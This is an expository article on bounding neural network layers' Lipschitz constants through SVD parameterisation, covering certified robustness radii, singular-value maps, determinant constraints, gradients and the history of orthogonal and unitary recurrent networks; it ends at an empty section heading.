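# Bounding neural network layers through the singular value decomposition

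## Spectral norms, Lipschitz constants and robustness

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as one score for each possible label, by passing it through a chain of layers. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector b (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every number in the result. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples, but it ordinarily doesn't limit how much a weight matrix can stretch the vectors it multiplies. When several matrices in a row stretch strongly, a change in the input too small to notice can cause a large change in the output.

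One way to limit how much a layer can stretch its input is to train its weight matrix in the form W = UΣVᵀ and keep the stretching factors, which are the diagonal entries of Σ, below a chosen value.

### How far a matrix stretches

A 2×2 matrix turns the circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes are the *singular values* of the matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and the perpendicular vector (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is 2.24 times as long. The two results are perpendicular and lie along the axes of the ellipse, so the singular values are 6.71 and 2.24. No entry of this matrix exceeds 5, so the size of the entries is a poor guide to how far a matrix can stretch a vector.

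The same is true in any number of dimensions. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the non-negative factors by which it stretches vectors along those input directions. The singular values together make up the *spectrum* of the matrix. The largest one is the *spectral norm*, written ‖W‖₂, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

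The *singular value decomposition* (SVD), W = UΣVᵀ, splits the action of W into three steps. Vᵀ turns the input until the special directions line up with the coordinate axes, Σ multiplies each coordinate by its singular value, and U turns the result into its final position. U and V are *orthogonal* matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so only Σ changes lengths.

### From one layer to a whole network

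A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, where the bars stand for Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the *Lipschitz constant* of f. A function with a constant of at most 1 is *1-Lipschitz*, meaning it never moves two points further apart. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known constant, the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down a condition of this type in 1864, in a study of Fourier series.

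The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer T(x) = Wx + b is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) proves this in an appendix. The bias cancels when we subtract two outputs, so T(x) − T(y) = W(x − y). Since x − y can be any nonzero vector, the largest possible ratio of output distance to input distance is the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's length, which is ‖W‖₂.

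The most common nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The distance between two positive numbers stays the same, two negative numbers both become zero, and a negative number moves closer to a positive one. Since the difference in each coordinate never grows, ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. Most other standard functions are too, but not all. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, calculated a constant of 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid (earlier papers had listed 1) and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Ten GELUs in a row contribute a factor of about 3.4 to the bound, even if every matrix has norm 1.

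These factors combine by multiplication. If f moves two points at most L₁ times as far apart, and g then moves the results at most L₂ times as far apart, the two together move them at most L₁L₂ times as far apart. A network of K linear layers with 1-Lipschitz functions between them therefore satisfies

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂.

Real architectures add further terms to the bound. A residual block, which adds its input x to the output of an inner function φ, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L(φ). Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature, contributes its largest scaling factor. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, pointed out that this factor can cancel the effect of limiting the weight matrices. The attention layers of transformers have no finite constant over all inputs, so they need separate treatment.

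The product of the layers' spectral norms also limits exploding gradients, the runaway growth of the error signal that training sends backwards through the layers. That signal passes through the transposes of the same matrices, and transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. Work on bounding singular values began with this problem in recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every step of a sequence. Over a hundred steps, a spectral norm of 1.1 permits growth by a factor of nearly 14,000.

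### Adversarial examples

Interest in the Lipschitz constant of image classifiers came from security. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by computing a malicious change to its input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They gave the name *adversarial examples* to altered images that a person cannot tell from the originals but that the network misclassifies.

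As Brau and colleagues recount, Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation. They treated the network as a cascade of operators, bounded how much each could amplify a change, and found that the bounds were very large. Their calculation was the product of spectral norms given above. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) write that, to their knowledge, it was the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. The explanation is incomplete because a large upper bound allows for high sensitivity without proving it, and the bound turns out to be far larger than the network's actual sensitivity.

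Ordinary networks can be sensitive to small changes in their input. Brau and colleagues measured how the top label's lead over its closest rival varied around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the lead was 10.2 at the photograph and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07.

Early defences mostly trained the network against known attacks or tried to filter out altered inputs. They had a poor record, and many of those accepted at one major conference in 2018 proved inadequate soon after the acceptances were announced. Testing a defence against known attacks gives little assurance against new ones. A proof that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction is appealing because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

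### The certified radius

Given a known Lipschitz constant, such a proof takes little extra computation. Suppose that a classifier computes one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score, and that its vector of scores has Lipschitz constant at most L. These are the scores before the final softmax step, which only converts them into probabilities. Let M be the *margin*, the highest score minus the second-highest.

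Now add a change δ to the input. The vector of scores moves by some vector d, whose length is at most L‖δ‖. A rival overtakes the winner only if d closes the gap between them. For a given length of d, the gap closes fastest when the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by equal amounts while every other score stays where it was. Each of the two then moves by ‖d‖/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2·‖d‖, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

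certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L).

With a score gap of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size could shift a single colour value by about 90 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by between one and two levels each. If the network has ten layers, each with spectral norm 1.1, the bound on L is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59, and the same gap certifies a radius of only 0.136. At a norm of 2 per layer, the bound is 1,024 and the radius is 0.0003, which is too small to be useful.

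The radius depends only on the ratio of the gap to L. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the gap and L by ten, so the radius stays the same. This is why the lead of 10.2 in the ResNet-56 example gave no protection, and why designers usually fix L at 1 and then train for a wide gap.

The certificate requires only one ordinary evaluation of the network, which produces the scores, because L needs computing only once. Exact verification of a ReLU network, by contrast, is NP-complete, and no known method scales to large networks. The certificate guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, so a confident wrong prediction is certified too. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

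### Why an ordinary network gets a useless bound

Any trained network of standard layers, attention aside, has a Lipschitz constant bounded by the product of its layers' spectral norms. For a network trained as usual, this product is nearly always far too large to give useful robustness radii.

The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. Otherwise the product is too large. For example, if the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, both have spectral norm 2 and the product is 4. But together, with ReLU between them, the two layers stretch nothing, so the true constant is 1.

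Scaman and Virmaux worked out how much this can matter. ReLU can realign vectors a little by switching coordinates off, but only a little. If the two directions are random and independent in a high-dimensional space, the best alignment that such switching can reach tends to 1/π. When each matrix also has one singular value far above the rest, the product overestimates the constant by a factor of about π at every nonlinear step, or about 100 for five layers. They describe this as the best case for improving on the product, since real layers are not independent of one another. They also trained small networks on inputs with only two coordinates, where a grid search over the whole input space finds the true constant quite accurately:

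| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Constant by grid search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

The true Lipschitz constant barely changes with depth, while the bound grows multiplicatively. A refined method that handles neighbouring layers in pairs reduced the last bound to 2,463, which is still more than a hundred times too high. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard in general, even for two-layer ReLU networks.

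The product bound is extremely loose at realistic scale. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on the large ImageNet collection. The bound exceeded the steepest slope measured at 200,000 of the images by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was already around 10²⁷ before training.

Their evidence suggests that the measured slope is closer than the product to the true Lipschitz constant. On a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, the steepest slope at the training points was 136, the product was 389, and a dense search over a million points gave 144. Using the measured slope in the radius formula would still be unsound. A slope measured at sample points can only underestimate the constant L, which makes the radius too large, and an attacker can look for the places that the sampling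 missed.

The bound becomes much tighter when the training objective depends on it. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed the bound L at every training step and added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong label, where c is the radius they wanted. The network then fits an example well only if the correct label's score leads by enough to certify that radius. On a small image classifier with ordinary training, their bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. With the new training, the bound was 1.42 times the steepest slope and the median radius was 1.02. So the looseness comes largely from how people train networks.

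The method lowers ordinary accuracy, and the loss grows with the size of the network. On a 16-layer network that reads house numbers from photographs, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, and half the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. A modified version raised that radius to 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%. In the extreme, the network that best meets a demand for ever larger radii gives the same answer to every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

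Tsuzuku and colleagues also did not fix the Lipschitz constant L in advance. Their objective discourages large norms but still allows them, so L is unknown until training ends. Keeping the singular values in Σ below a limit fixes the bound on each layer before training starts.

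## How the parameterisation works and why the bound holds

To keep a layer's spectral norm below a chosen value c, one can compute its weight matrix from other trained numbers instead of training the matrix directly. For a square layer with n inputs and n outputs, one group of these numbers determines an orthogonal matrix U, another determines an orthogonal matrix V, and the remaining n numbers p₁, …, pₙ determine the singular values σ₁, …, σₙ on the diagonal of Σ. Each time the layer is used, the program computes W = UΣVᵀ and multiplies the input by W. Gradient descent changes only the trained numbers, and any values they take give a W with spectral norm below c.

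This adds computation to every training step. But as Brau and colleagues point out, one can compute W once after training and store it, so the layer then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Several formulas turn free numbers into an orthogonal matrix. One takes the matrix exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … of a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The result is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. *Neural Gaussian Scale-Space Fields* (Mujkanovic, Nsampi et al., 2024) builds both U and V this way in networks that represent images and 3D shapes as functions of position. Its 3×3 weight matrix has nine free numbers, three each for U, Σ and V. Products of Householder reflections also work, as in *What if Neural Networks had SVDs?* (2020).

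A non-square m×n matrix has r = min(m, n) singular values. Σ is an r×r matrix, and U (m×r) and V (n×r) have orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. For a layer that turns 512 features into 10 scores, U is 10×10, V is 512×10, and there are only ten singular values to limit.

### Why the norm equals the largest singular value

Since UᵀU = I, any vector z satisfies ‖Uz‖² = zᵀUᵀUz = zᵀz = ‖z‖², so multiplying by U leaves lengths unchanged. If V is square, multiplying by Vᵀ does too. Take any input x and write y = Vᵀx, which is as long as x. Then

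‖Wx‖² = ‖UΣy‖² = ‖Σy‖² = σ₁²y₁² + … + σₙ²yₙ² ≤ (max σᵢ)² · ‖y‖² = (max σᵢ)² · ‖x‖².

No input therefore grows by more than a factor of max σᵢ, and one input grows by exactly that much. If σₖ is the largest singular value and x is vₖ, the k-th column of V, then y has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so ‖Wx‖ = σₖ. Hence ‖W‖₂ = max σᵢ. For a square matrix, the same steps with the inequality reversed show that every input is scaled by at least min σᵢ.

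If W has more columns than rows, Vᵀx keeps only the part of x in the span of V's columns. Then ‖y‖ ≤ ‖x‖, as the proof requires, and vₖ still reaches the maximum. If W has more rows than columns, V is square and U has orthonormal columns, so the proof is unchanged.

The bound applies to the output vector as a whole. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that their networks tended to satisfy it by making the output channels similar, which washed out the colours of images. They dropped the SVD form for the last matrix and scaled each of its rows to length 1. Each output channel is then 1-Lipschitz, but the norm of a matrix with three such rows can be as large as √3.

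### From a free number to a singular value

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(p) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as p runs from −∞ to +∞. Most versions of the method use it to turn a free number p into a limited singular value σ, but there are alternatives:

| Map | Values of σ | Slope dσ/dp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c · sigmoid(p) | strictly between 0 and c | σ(1 − σ/c), at most c/4 |
| 1 + 2m(sigmoid(p) − ½) | strictly between 1 − m and 1 + m | at most m/2, near 0 at both ends |
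| clip p to the range 0 to c | 0 to c, ends included | 1 inside the range, 0 outside |
| pᵢ / max \|pⱼ\| | −1 to 1, at least one at ±1 | depends on every p |

With c · sigmoid(p), a singular value σ moves slowly near the limit c, whether it is approaching the limit or leaving it. At σ = 0.999c the slope is about 0.001c, compared with c/4 in the middle of the range. Plain gradient descent multiplies by this slope twice, once when it converts the gradient for σ into a gradient for p, and again when the change in p changes σ. With c = 1, the same gradient for σ moves it about 60,000 times less at 0.999 than at 0.5. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, remove one of the two factors.

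The initial value of p also needs care. Starting every p at 0 sets every singular value to c/2, so with c = 1, ten such layers shrink a signal by a factor of 1,024. Starting at σ = 0.99 instead requires p ≈ 4.6, where the slope of σ with respect to p is only 0.0099.

Centring the range on 1 avoids this, because p = 0 then gives σ = 1 at the steepest point of the curve. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2017) uses this map, in which m is the spectral margin. The map also limits how much W can shrink a vector. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, can't exceed (1 + m)/(1 − m), or 1.22 for m = 0.1. But the norm can now be as large as 1 + m, so fifty layers with m = 0.01 allow growth by a factor of 1.64. *Stabilizing Gradients for Deep Neural Networks via Efficient SVD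 Parameterization* (Zhang, Lei and Dhillon, 2018) gives the range an adjustable centre σ* and half-width r. Choosing σ* = c − r puts the top of the range at c.

A narrow band also slows training, because the slope is proportional to m and never exceeds 0.005 at m = 0.01. Vorontsov and colleagues compensated by dividing the learning rate for p by 2m.

Clipping can reach the limit exactly, but its behaviour depends on where the program applies it. If the program clips inside the formula for W, any p above c receives a gradient of zero, so the clipped value stays at c even when lowering it would reduce the loss. If the program instead clips p itself after every training step, the gradient still reaches p, which can move below c when that would reduce the loss. Adding a penalty such as (σ − 1)², which both recurrent-network papers also mention, does not block the gradient anywhere, but it also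 does not guarantee that σ stays within the limit.

*Spectral Tensor Train Parameterization of Deep Learning Layers* (2021) divides all the values by the largest absolute value. The layer's norm is therefore always exactly 1 and can never be smaller.

A bound of this kind doesn't need U and V. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) starts from an unrestricted matrix W and computes M = γW(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2), with γ and α positive. For each singular value s of W, M has the singular value γs/√(α + s²) along the same directions, and this is always below γ. The drawbacks are that every training step requires an inverse matrix square root, and that the singular values never appear as separate numbers to inspect or set.

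### A 2×2 example

Let U be a rotation by 30°, V a rotation by 45°, p = (2, −1) and c = 1. The sigmoid gives σ = (0.881, 0.269), and multiplying out UΣVᵀ gives

W ≈ [[0.634, 0.444], [0.147, 0.476]].

The largest stretch is 0.881, in the direction v₁ = (0.707, 0.707). Now suppose that training pushes p₁ up to 10. Then σ₁ = 0.99995 and

W ≈ [[0.707, 0.517], [0.189, 0.518]].

This matrix sends v₁ to (0.86599, 0.49998), which has length 0.99995. However large p₁ becomes, the norm stays below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once p exceeds about 17, so in practice the norm can equal the limit, but the formula still can't produce a norm above it.

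### Which matrices the form can reach

The formula can still represent useful matrices whose norm is below the limit, because every matrix has an SVD. *Volumes of orthogonal groups and unitary groups* (2015) uses eigenvectors to prove that the SVD exists, and a version of that proof for a square W follows.

The matrix WᵀW is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1. Let σᵢ = ‖Wvᵢ‖ and, wherever σᵢ is not zero, uᵢ = Wvᵢ/σᵢ. Each uᵢ has length 1, and any two are perpendicular because uᵢᵀuⱼ = vᵢᵀ(WᵀW)vⱼ/(σᵢσⱼ), and (WᵀW)vⱼ is a multiple of vⱼ, which is perpendicular to vᵢ. If some σᵢ are zero, the remaining columns of U can be any vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to the uᵢ already defined. With the vᵢ as the columns of V and the σᵢ on the diagonal of Σ, WV = UΣ, so W = UΣVᵀ.

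Because ‖W‖₂ is the largest singular value of W, ‖W‖₂ ≤ c means that every σᵢ is at most c. The matrices UΣVᵀ with singular values from 0 to c are therefore exactly the matrices of norm at most c. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result when U and V are built from Householder reflections, for square and non-square W.

A sigmoid never gives σ = c or σ = 0, so it misses every matrix in this set that has norm exactly c or maps some direction to zero. With c = 1, the missing matrices include the identity and all rotations. Reachable matrices come arbitrarily close to each missing one, because changing every singular value by at most ε changes W by at most ε in spectral norm. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025), which presents a method for adjusting large pretrained models, has a similar gap in one of its maps and reports that it has no practical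 effect. But if a task needs many singular values at the limit, training slows as they approach it because the sigmoid's slope goes to zero.

Some formulas can reach the bound exactly. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) proves that W = 2AᵀB, with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, reaches every matrix of norm at most 1. With single numbers in place of matrices, a = cos θ and b = sin θ satisfy the condition, and 2ab = sin 2θ, which equals 1 at the finite value θ = 45°. The slope still falls to zero there, but close to the bound it is much larger than the sigmoid's. At σ = 0.999 it is 0.089, compared with 0.001 for the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues extend the formula so that each singular value has its own limit.

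### Counting parameters

An n×n orthogonal matrix has n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, the same as the number of entries above the diagonal of a skew-symmetric matrix. Two such matrices and n singular values give n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)/2 + n = n², the number of entries in W. The count also matches for an m×n matrix with m ≤ n, where U contributes m(m − 1)/2, V contributes nm − m(m + 1)/2 and Σ contributes m, which adds up to mn. The Householder version of Zhang and colleagues stores slightly more numbers, n² + 2n in the square case, but the lengths of its 2n reflection vectors have no effect on W.

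Many choices of U, Σ and V give the same W. Since W is the sum of the terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, it does not change if uᵢ and vᵢ both switch sign or if the terms are reordered. A 3×3 matrix with three different non-zero singular values therefore has 2³ · 3! = 48 decompositions. If k singular values are equal, multiplying the matching columns of U and V by the same k×k orthogonal matrix also leaves W unchanged, so there are infinitely many decompositions. If all n values equal c, then W = cUVᵀ, and n(n − 1)/2 of the free parameters have no effect on W.

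None of this affects the bound, and the sign freedom is sometimes useful. Wang and colleagues build their orthonormal columns with the Cayley transform, which divides I − Z by I + Z instead of using an exponential. This formula can't produce −I, but they show that some set of paired sign flips always turns the required matrix into one the formula can produce. The flips cancel in W, so the full parameterisation still covers every allowed W.

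### The determinant trap

The determinant of a square matrix is negative if the matrix turns space into its mirror image. An orthogonal matrix has determinant +1 or −1, so

det W = det U · (σ₁σ₂ … σₙ) · det V.

If det U and det V have the same sign and every σᵢ is positive, det W is positive. In the 2×2 example, det W = 0.881 × 0.269 = 0.237, and no choice of p or pair of rotations can make it negative. In one dimension, W = σ is positive, so it can't equal −0.5.

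Common constructions have this problem. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A always has determinant +1, because exp(tA) is the identity at t = 0 and its determinant can't jump to −1 as t increases to 1. Every Householder reflection has determinant −1, so building each factor from n of them gives both determinants the same sign. The coverage theorem of Zhang and colleagues avoids the problem by allowing a reflection vector to be zero, which by their definition gives the identity, but gradient descent is very unlikely to reach exactly zero. Methods that update U and V directly by small rotations keep the determinant signs the two matrices started with.

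The size of the loss depends on the target matrix T. If T has negative determinant, a straight line from T to any matrix with positive determinant must cross a matrix with determinant zero, and the nearest such matrix to T lies at a distance equal to T's smallest singular value. With c · sigmoid(p), some reachable matrices are arbitrarily close to that distance from T, so the error is small if T's smallest singular value is small. With the band 1 ± m, both ends of the line have singular values of at least 1 − m, so the error is at least 2(1 − m) for any such T whose singular values lie in the band.

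In a plain chain of layers, the rest of the network can often make up for this. Swapping two hidden units multiplies the matrix before them by a permutation of determinant −1, and exchanging two columns of the next matrix compensates for the swap. Functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, so the network's output doesn't change. Repeating this moves the unwanted sign down the chain to a layer without a sign restriction, which in the networks of Mujkanovic and colleagues can be the last layer, with its normalised rows. This doesn't work in a recurrent network, because the output of W feeds back into W. Renumbering the units then permutes the rows and columns together, which leaves the determinant unchanged.

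The simplest repair is to allow negative entries in Σ, for example by using c · tanh(p), which runs from −c to c. The norm is then max |σᵢ|, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Only one entry needs to be signed, because negating both σₙ and the last column of a factor with determinant −1 gives that factor determinant +1 without changing the product. *Phase transitions and macroscopic limits in a BGK model of body-attitude coordination* (2019), a mathematical study of particles that align their orientations, uses this form for 3×3 matrices under the name "special SVD", with d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ |d₃|. Dividing by the largest absolute value also allows signs. However, *Spectral Tensor Train Parameterization of Deep Learning Layers* starts every value at 1 and optionally adds a penalty that grows without limit as a value approaches zero, which makes it difficult again for a value to change sign.

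Another repair multiplies one factor by a fixed diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s. Gradient descent can't optimise these signs because they are discrete, so a designer who wants a narrow band around 1 has to pick the sign of the determinant before training. In *Quasi-SVD*, Hahne (2026) tested such a diagonal in a neural network that factorises matrices from medical imaging and found no effect on accuracy or stability. This is weak evidence about the trap, because the method fixed only the determinant of U. Hahne proves that U can always have determinant +1 if V is free to have determinant −1. When det U = −1, changing the sign of one column of U and the matching column of V makes det U = +1 without changing W.

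The determinant restriction does not exclude any non-square matrices. If W has fewer rows than columns and V is extended to a full square matrix, at least one column of V has no singular value attached and so does not affect W. If U has determinant −1, flipping the signs of one of its columns and the matching column of V makes it +1 without changing W. If V then has determinant −1, flipping the sign of an unused column makes it +1, again without changing W.

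### Gradients of the factors

Let ℓ be the loss and G the matrix of its partial derivatives with respect to the entries of W, which ordinary backpropagation supplies. A small change dW changes the loss by the sum of Gⱼₖ · dWⱼₖ over all entries. Changing σᵢ alone by a small amount dσᵢ changes W by dσᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ, whose entry in row j and column k is dσᵢ · Uⱼᵢ · Vₖᵢ. Therefore

dℓ = dσᵢ · Σⱼₖ Uⱼᵢ Gⱼₖ Vₖᵢ, which gives ∂ℓ/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀ G vᵢ.

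The gradient for pᵢ is the gradient for σᵢ times the slope of the map. In the 2×2 example, suppose the loss is the top-left entry of W, so G has a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. Then ∂ℓ/∂σ₁ = 0.866 × 0.707 = 0.612, and ∂ℓ/∂p₁ = 0.612 × 0.105 = 0.064 at p₁ = 2. At p₁ = 10 the gradient for σ₁ is still 0.612, but the gradient for p₁ is only 0.00003.

The same reasoning gives the gradients GVΣ for U and GᵀUΣ for V, which the program then converts into gradients for the free numbers behind each factor. Column i of both GVΣ and GᵀUΣ contains the factor σᵢ, so a singular value near zero nearly freezes its pair of directions, and a layer that starts at W = 0 can at first change only its singular values. Wang and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because A and B can't both be small, and at least one of them keeps a useful gradient.

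More subtly, equal singular values stop gradient descent from moving W in some directions. Take W = I with U = V = I and σ = (1, 1). Small rotations of U and V can change W only by multiples of [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], and changing the singular values affects only the diagonal. No small change of the parameters moves W towards [[1, ε], [ε, 1]] to first order, although the form can represent that matrix. An n×n layer with all singular values equal starts with n(n − 1)/2 such blocked directions, one for each pair of singular values. Small rotations can move W in a pair's direction in proportion to the difference between the two values, so training gets past the problem once the values spread out. A band started at p = 0 has this problem because its singular values all start equal.

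The parameterisation only multiplies factors together, so its gradients stay finite and training never has to differentiate an SVD algorithm. The derivatives of an SVD contain terms of the form 1/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²), which grow without limit as two singular values approach each other.

### When U and V are only nearly orthogonal

The norm proof assumes that U and V are exactly orthogonal, but rounding and approximate formulas introduce small errors. Some methods only penalise departures from orthogonality instead of enforcing it. *Constrained Block Nonlinear Neural Dynamical Models* (Skomski, Vasisht and colleagues, 2021) does this in a method called soft SVD, which uses a sigmoid to keep the singular values between two limits. *On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control* (2018) uses similar penalties on UᵀU − I and VᵀV − I for image-generating networks.

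Suppose that ‖UᵀU − I‖₂ and ‖VᵀV − I‖₂ are both at most δ. For any z,

‖Uz‖² = zᵀz + zᵀ(UᵀU − I)z ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

so ‖U‖₂ ≤ √(1 + δ). The same holds for V and, since transposing leaves the norm unchanged, for Vᵀ. Multiplying the three norms gives

‖W‖₂ ≤ √(1 + δ) · max σᵢ · √(1 + δ) = (1 + δ) · max σᵢ.

This can't be improved without knowing more about the errors, because scaling two exactly orthogonal matrices by √(1 + δ) gives equality.

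With δ = 0.001 and all singular values at most 1, fifty layers have a combined bound of 1.001⁵⁰ = 1.051. For a score gap of 0.5, this reduces the certified radius from 0.354 (at L = 1) to 0.336. At δ = 0.01 the combined bound is 1.64, and at δ = 0.1 it is 117, which makes the certificate useless. If δ is known, lowering the limit on the singular values from c to c/(1 + δ) restores the original guarantee.

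The guarantee depends on correctly measuring δ, the spectral norm of the error matrix, which can be much larger than any single entry. If U has 512 columns and every entry of UᵀU is too large by 0.001, then δ is 0.512. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm, so it gives a safe value for δ.

Exact formulas also need checking if the program truncates them. Hahne's matrix exponential makes the orthogonality error of U up to 100 times smaller than a penalty does, but by default it sums only the first few terms of the series for speed. If the sum stops at the ninth power, the error in UᵀU is below one millionth for rotations of up to one radian, but about 0.05 for a half-turn.

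## 2015 to 2017: from orthogonal recurrent networks to a bounded spectrum

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read in a vector h, the hidden state. At step t it computes

hₜ = φ(Whₜ₋₁ + Exₜ + b),

where xₜ is the new element, E is the matrix that feeds it in, and φ is a function such as tanh. Because W is the same at every step, the effect of a singular value slightly above or below 1 compounds over the whole sequence.

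### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analysed how this affects training in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Going back from step t to an earlier step k multiplies the error signal by t − k factors, each the product of Wᵀ and a diagonal matrix of slopes of φ. If γ is the steepest slope of φ (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid), each factor has norm at most γ‖W‖₂. When γ‖W‖₂ is below 1, the signal shrinks exponentially with distance, which is the *vanishing gradient* problem. With tanh and ‖W‖₂ = 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal can remain after 100 steps, so the network can hardly learn that an early element affects a late output. When γ‖W‖₂ is above 1, the gradient can explode.

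The singular values limit this growth but do not determine it. The matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has a largest singular value of 1.618, and 1.618¹⁰⁰ is about 8 × 10²⁰. Yet its hundredth power is [[1, 100], [0, 1]], whose norm is only about 100, because the matrix turns the vector it stretches most away from its original direction. Powers of a matrix grow exponentially only if an eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, and here both eigenvalues are 1. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019) proved in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* that powers of triangular matrices of this kind grow polynomially with the number of steps. Orthogonal matrices are the simple case, since their eigenvalues and singular values all have absolute value 1.

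Pascanu and colleagues proposed *gradient clipping*, which rescales the gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. This limits exploding gradients but can't restore vanished ones. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, adds gates that are trained to control what the hidden state keeps and discards. Gates help in practice, but as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) points out, their design doesn't bound the gradient.

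### Unitary networks

Multiplying the error signal by an orthogonal W at each step does not change its length. In *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016, first released in 2015), Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio proved that with an orthogonal W and ReLU, the gradient at an earlier step is never longer than the gradient at the last step. Gradients therefore cannot explode, however long the sequence, but they can still vanish because ReLU can zero out parts of the signal.

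An ordinary gradient step does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* builds the recurrent matrix W as a product of simple matrices that are always unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. The product contains three diagonal matrices, two Householder reflections, a fixed permutation, a Fourier transform and its inverse. For n hidden units it has only 7n trained parameters, and multiplying by it takes on the order of n log n operations instead of n². The activation function φ is modReLU, which adds a trained bias to the absolute value of each complex number, replaces negative results with zero and keeps the number's angle.

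They tested the network on the copy task, a standard test of memory. The input is ten random symbols from an alphabet of eight, followed by T steps that are blank except for a marker at the end. The network must then output the ten symbols in order. With about 6,500 parameters per model, an LSTM did better than guessing only at T = 100, while the unitary network solved every length they tried, up to 500.

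They also fed in images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection one pixel at a time, which gives sequences of 784 steps. With the pixels in order, the LSTM reached 98.2% accuracy and the unitary network 95.1%. When the pixels were shuffled by a fixed random permutation, which put related pixels far apart in the sequence, the unitary network reached 91.4% and the LSTM 88%.

Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016) showed in *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* that the 7n-parameter formula of Arjovsky and colleagues misses almost all n×n unitary matrices once n exceeds 7. These matrices form a set of dimension n², and a smooth formula with fewer than n² parameters covers only a part of it with zero volume. Wisdom and colleagues instead trained W directly over the full set. Their network solved the copy task at T = 1,000 after about 2,000 training iterations. At T = 2,000,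 it did no better than guessing for about 5,000 iterations, then solved the task. The 7n-parameter version never improved on guessing at either length.

The extra capacity made little difference on digit classification. With 512 units, the full version used about 16 times as many parameters as the restricted one. Its accuracy was higher on shuffled pixels (94.1% against 93.3%) but lower on ordered pixels (96.9% against 97.5%), where an LSTM did best with 98.2%.

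Vorontsov and colleagues suspected that strict orthogonality limited what these networks could represent and made them harder to train. An orthogonal W can't discard information, because it keeps every component of the hidden state at full strength. It also can't amplify the state to offset the shrinking caused by a function such as tanh. They tested this by training W in its SVD form, which they write as USVᵀ, and controlling how far the singular values in S could depart from 1.

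### The Cayley update

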